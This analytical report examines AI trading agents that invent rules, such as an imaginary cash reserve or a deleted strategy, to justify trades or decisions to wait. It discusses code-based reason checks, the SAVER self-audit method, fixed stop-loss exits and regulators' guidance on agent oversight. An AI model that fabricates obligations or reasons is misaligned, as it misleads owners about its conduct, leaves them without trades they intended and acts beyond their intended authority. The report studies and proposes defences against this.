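A better approach starts with the owner's conditions instead of the agent's explanation. On every turn, the harness would test each active strategy in code. If the price had fallen 15% and the agent still chose to observe, the harness would flag the turn, whatever reason the agent gave. This would catch the refusals that matter most to an owner but miss those where the mandate left the decision to the agent's judgement.

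The harness could also keep invented reasons out of the memory log. It would record the agent's decision to observe but omit any obligation that failed the check, so the agent would not read about a nonexistent reserve five minutes later. Agents would need a plain way to say they saw no good trade. Otherwise, requiring a citation might encourage them to make one up.

### Self-auditing before action

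Judging whether a real passage supports a particular action takes some understanding of language, so it may need a model. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, built a system called SAVER in which an agent audits its own reasoning before acting on it. They score a reasoning trace τ with *L* steps by the share of steps that lack support:

*U*(τ) = (1/*L*) Σ 𝟙[Γ(*s*ₗ | *x*, *H*ₗ, *E*ₗ) < ε].

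Γ measures, from 0 to 1, how well the task *x*, the earlier steps *H*ₗ and the available evidence *E*ₗ support step *s*ₗ. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 when Γ is below the threshold ε, set at 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

The model first writes four candidate traces, each in a different reasoning style, and the system picks two that differ in structure. An auditor then looks for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, unjustified inferences and circular reasoning. For each fault, it gives the location and a test the correction must pass. The model rewrites only the faulty steps, and the audit repeats for up to ten rounds. In one example, the model estimated an arena's capacity as 3,700 because similar arenas held 3,500 to 4,000 people. The auditor flagged the guess and required a sentence from a source that stated the number. An invented cash threshold is a similar error.

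Yuan and colleagues tested SAVER on question answering with models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

| Method | Correct answers | Traces with no detected fault | Unsupported steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 38.3% | 24.9% | 27.4% |
| Debate between several agents | 43.1% | 36.7% | 23.9% |
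| SAVER | 43.7% | 81.4% | 9.1% |
| SAVER without auditing | 43.8% | 42.7% | 26.7% |
| SAVER without repair | 44.0% | 33.7% | 37.6% |

The audits made the reasoning much cleaner by this measure but didn't make the answers more accurate. SAVER answered slightly more questions correctly with auditing or repair switched off, so its accuracy advantage over ordinary reasoning must have come from something else, probably choosing among several candidates. An audited trading agent might likewise give better-supported reasons but make much the same trades.

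The fault counts also favour SAVER somewhat, because SAVER repaired its traces with the same auditing protocol that scored the results. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor depends on the underlying model and shares its biases. A model biased towards keeping a reserve in every portfolio could approve a reserve rule it had invented, whereas a text search would not find the rule's wording. A harness could run the text search first and use a model only to judge whether a genuine quotation supports the trade. Auditing only turns with an order would keep costs down, since only about one turn in 25 in DX Terminal Pro included an order, but it would again miss invented reasons to wait.

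### Fixed exits against stronger wording

By September, DXRG had come to favour changing software over changing instructions, a principle that Barton and colleagues call "mechanism over exhortation". Their main evidence comes from attaching two fixed exits to each DXAP position when it opens, one that closes the position after a 2% loss and another that closes it after a 4% gain. These exits improved the result by 39.0 basis points per position (interval 21.3 to 56.5) compared with the agents' actual exits. A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, so the improvement is about $20 on a $5,000 position.

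Most of it came from preventing disasters. The fixed exits improved the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation by 717 basis points on average, and the other 6,195 by 16.6. Weighted by their numbers, these give

(205 × 717 + 6,195 × 16.6) / 6,400 ≈ 39.0,

with about 60% of the total from the liquidations. The exits did not make the fleet profitable. Barton and colleagues tried 16 exit policies, and the best still lost 9.5 basis points per position, with an interval that included zero.

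A position can close in only one way, so at least one side of this comparison was reconstructed from recorded prices. The simulated accounts had no slippage, but in a crash a real stop-loss would often sell below its set price. The levels would also have been wrong for DX Terminal Pro, where a price had to rise about 4.8% to cover the fees of buying and selling.

Fixed exits remove a decision for which the agent could fabricate a rule, because the position closes automatically when the price reaches the stop. They don't prevent the agent from inventing reasons to buy or to wait. The mechanism can also fail. In one 48-hour period, a quota error left 24 of 35 new DXAP positions without their protective orders. Barton and colleagues propose a single operation that opens a position together with its protection.

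DXRG's own prompt edits are a counterexample to its principle. In tests, rewording the prompt cut fabricated sell rules from 57% to 3%, a far larger change than most of the laboratory's software fixes produced. Even in the September paper, a prompt that encouraged restraint scored best in a comparison of templates, though that result is provisional.

The different sources of the two faults help reconcile the findings. Making agents state their liquidation distance did not change the settings that mostly determined leverage. An invented rule comes from how the model reads text, so editing the text is a sensible repair. Barton and colleagues also count a change in what the prompt displays as a mechanism, so moving a fee warning counts as both a mechanism and an edit. They report no test comparing a software check with rewording as a fix for fabricated rules. After the edits, invented rules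 still appeared in 6% to 13% of live trades, and a reason check would be a natural addition for those.

Barton and colleagues propose another check on finished orders, using a small language model to estimate liquidation risk. When it flagged the riskiest 10% of positions, it caught 71 of the 205 liquidations, compared with 57 for a method based on ordinary market and account data. About eight of every nine flags were false alarms, which might be acceptable for a warning but would be expensive for an automatic block. The check also doesn't assess the reasons for a trade, so it can miss a small, safe trade based entirely on an invented rule.

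### What better models change

Better models make fewer mistakes in constructing orders. In an internal DXRG test, models had to prepare an Ethereum swap that suited a given portfolio and market. Barton and colleagues report that Claude 4 succeeded 87% of the time in May 2025 and Claude 4.6 succeeded 96% of the time in March 2026. Adding a harness like DX Terminal Pro's raised Claude 4.6's success rate to 99.9%. Per 1,000 attempts, failures fell from 130 to 40 with the newer model, and then to 1 with the harness. They give no result for Claude 4 with the harness, so the older model might have done nearly as well with it.

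This 99.9% is separate from the settlement rate, which is also 99.9%. Neither figure measures fabrication, so a model that correctly prepares a swap to meet a reserve requirement it invented succeeds on both.

Better models made no measurable difference to the quality of trading decisions. In June 2026, DXRG replayed 416 situations from DXAP with three frontier models. Barton and colleagues scored each choice by its regret, which is how far it fell short of the best achievable result in that situation. Average regret ranged only from 263.27 to 264.37 basis points, and no difference was statistically significant. When the models had to pick a trade, their choices ranked about as well as random ones. The models may have tied because nothing in the prompt predicts prices over such a short period, which would leave a more capable model no way to do better.

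In the repeated runs described earlier, claude-fable-5 changed its choice far less often than the two Qwen models. Barton and colleagues point out that consistency and correctness are separate, and several trades may fit the same loose strategy. A consistent model is easier to test by replay, but it may also produce the same fabricated rule every time.

Cost differed even more. Running all 416 situations cost $8.25 with qwen3.7-plus and $203.61 with claude-fable-5. At those rates, the 231,638 turns in DXAP's record would have cost about $4,600 with qwen3.7-plus or $113,000 with claude-fable-5. A developer worried about invented rules could use the cheaper model and spend some of the savings on checks.

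Neither paper gives a fabrication rate by model, and DXRG's live rates all come from a single Qwen model. Results from other tasks suggest that the choice of model matters. GPT-4o hallucinated more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet when instructions were unclear, and one model produced most of the imaginary safeguards in the board-game experiment. Before launch, DXRG compared models on 250 trading situations with four replies each, but a Claude model picked the best and worst replies and didn't count invented rules. Barton and colleagues suspect from the comparison that following instructions literally is valuable in a trading agent, but they say this still needs a direct test.

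A reason check could supply the missing figures. A researcher would run several models on the same saved situations and use code to count how often each cited a rule that was absent, expired or misquoted. The code would apply the same standard to every model, which avoids the doubts about DXRG's unvalidated labeller. A model that cited vague but real text would score too well, so people would still need to read a sample.

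DXRG fine-tuned a model on 41,203 turns from its harness and reports an early improvement on its internal benchmark, from 119 to 96 (lower is better). If such records contain invented reasons, as 41–54% of DX Terminal Pro's observations did, a model could learn to produce more of them. The reason check could remove turns with invented reasons before training.

### Order records and regulators

Checking an agent's reasons for a trade requires an accurate record of the rules in force at the time. DX Terminal Pro stored the full prompt for each call with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the text changes. In DXAP, Barton and colleagues match each past trade to the prompt template and settings that applied on that turn, never to the current ones. If they used the current ones, they would wrongly label a trade as fabricated when the owner had deleted the strategy a week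 after the trade. They propose a ledger that would store these versions, and the information the agent saw, with every order. The ledger would also help trace a ghost strategy by showing whether the harness had sent the deleted text or the agent had kept it in memory.

US brokers have heard similar advice from FINRA, the industry body that oversees them. According to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA describes keeping logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which model version a firm used and when. It also lists the risk of agents acting "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, repeats that risk and names trade execution among the uses that firms are exploring, but his post creates no new requirements. The distinction between actual and intended authority fits fabricated rules well,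 because a DX Terminal Pro agent that sold to rebuild an imaginary reserve had the authority to sell, but its owner had never intended the sale.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets non-binding standards for the world's financial regulators, comes closest to describing the problem. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reports that the FSB's June draft warned that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing, and suggested human approval for transactions above certain thresholds. The final guidance, published on October 15, dropped a suggestion to treat agents as "synthetic employees". CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the guidance instead tells firms that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*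 (2026) quotes another warning, that an agent's actions can change when it receives new prompts, which is a good reason to record prompt versions.

Requiring human approval for trades above a set value would catch few fabricated rules in a system like DXRG's. Its trades averaged roughly $67 ($20 million of volume over about 300,000 actions), and an observation has no value to compare with a threshold. A failed reason check would be a more useful trigger for approval.

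Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, is more concerned with many agents making the same mistake. The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports her warning that agents could amplify volatility if they respond alike, especially if they drift from their original goals. The bank is studying circuit breakers that would limit or stop trading across a market. These could contain a wave of sales if many agents fabricated the same rule, but they can't make agents buy if such a rule keeps them all waiting.

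In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) in November as guidance for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that a regulated firm remains responsible for meeting its obligations even if another company supplies the agent. Firms must also consider their liability when they accept instructions from an agent. A bank that accepts such instructions usually sees the order but not the prompt behind it. It can check the balance and the size of the order, but it can check the reason only if the agent's operator sends the relevant record with the order.
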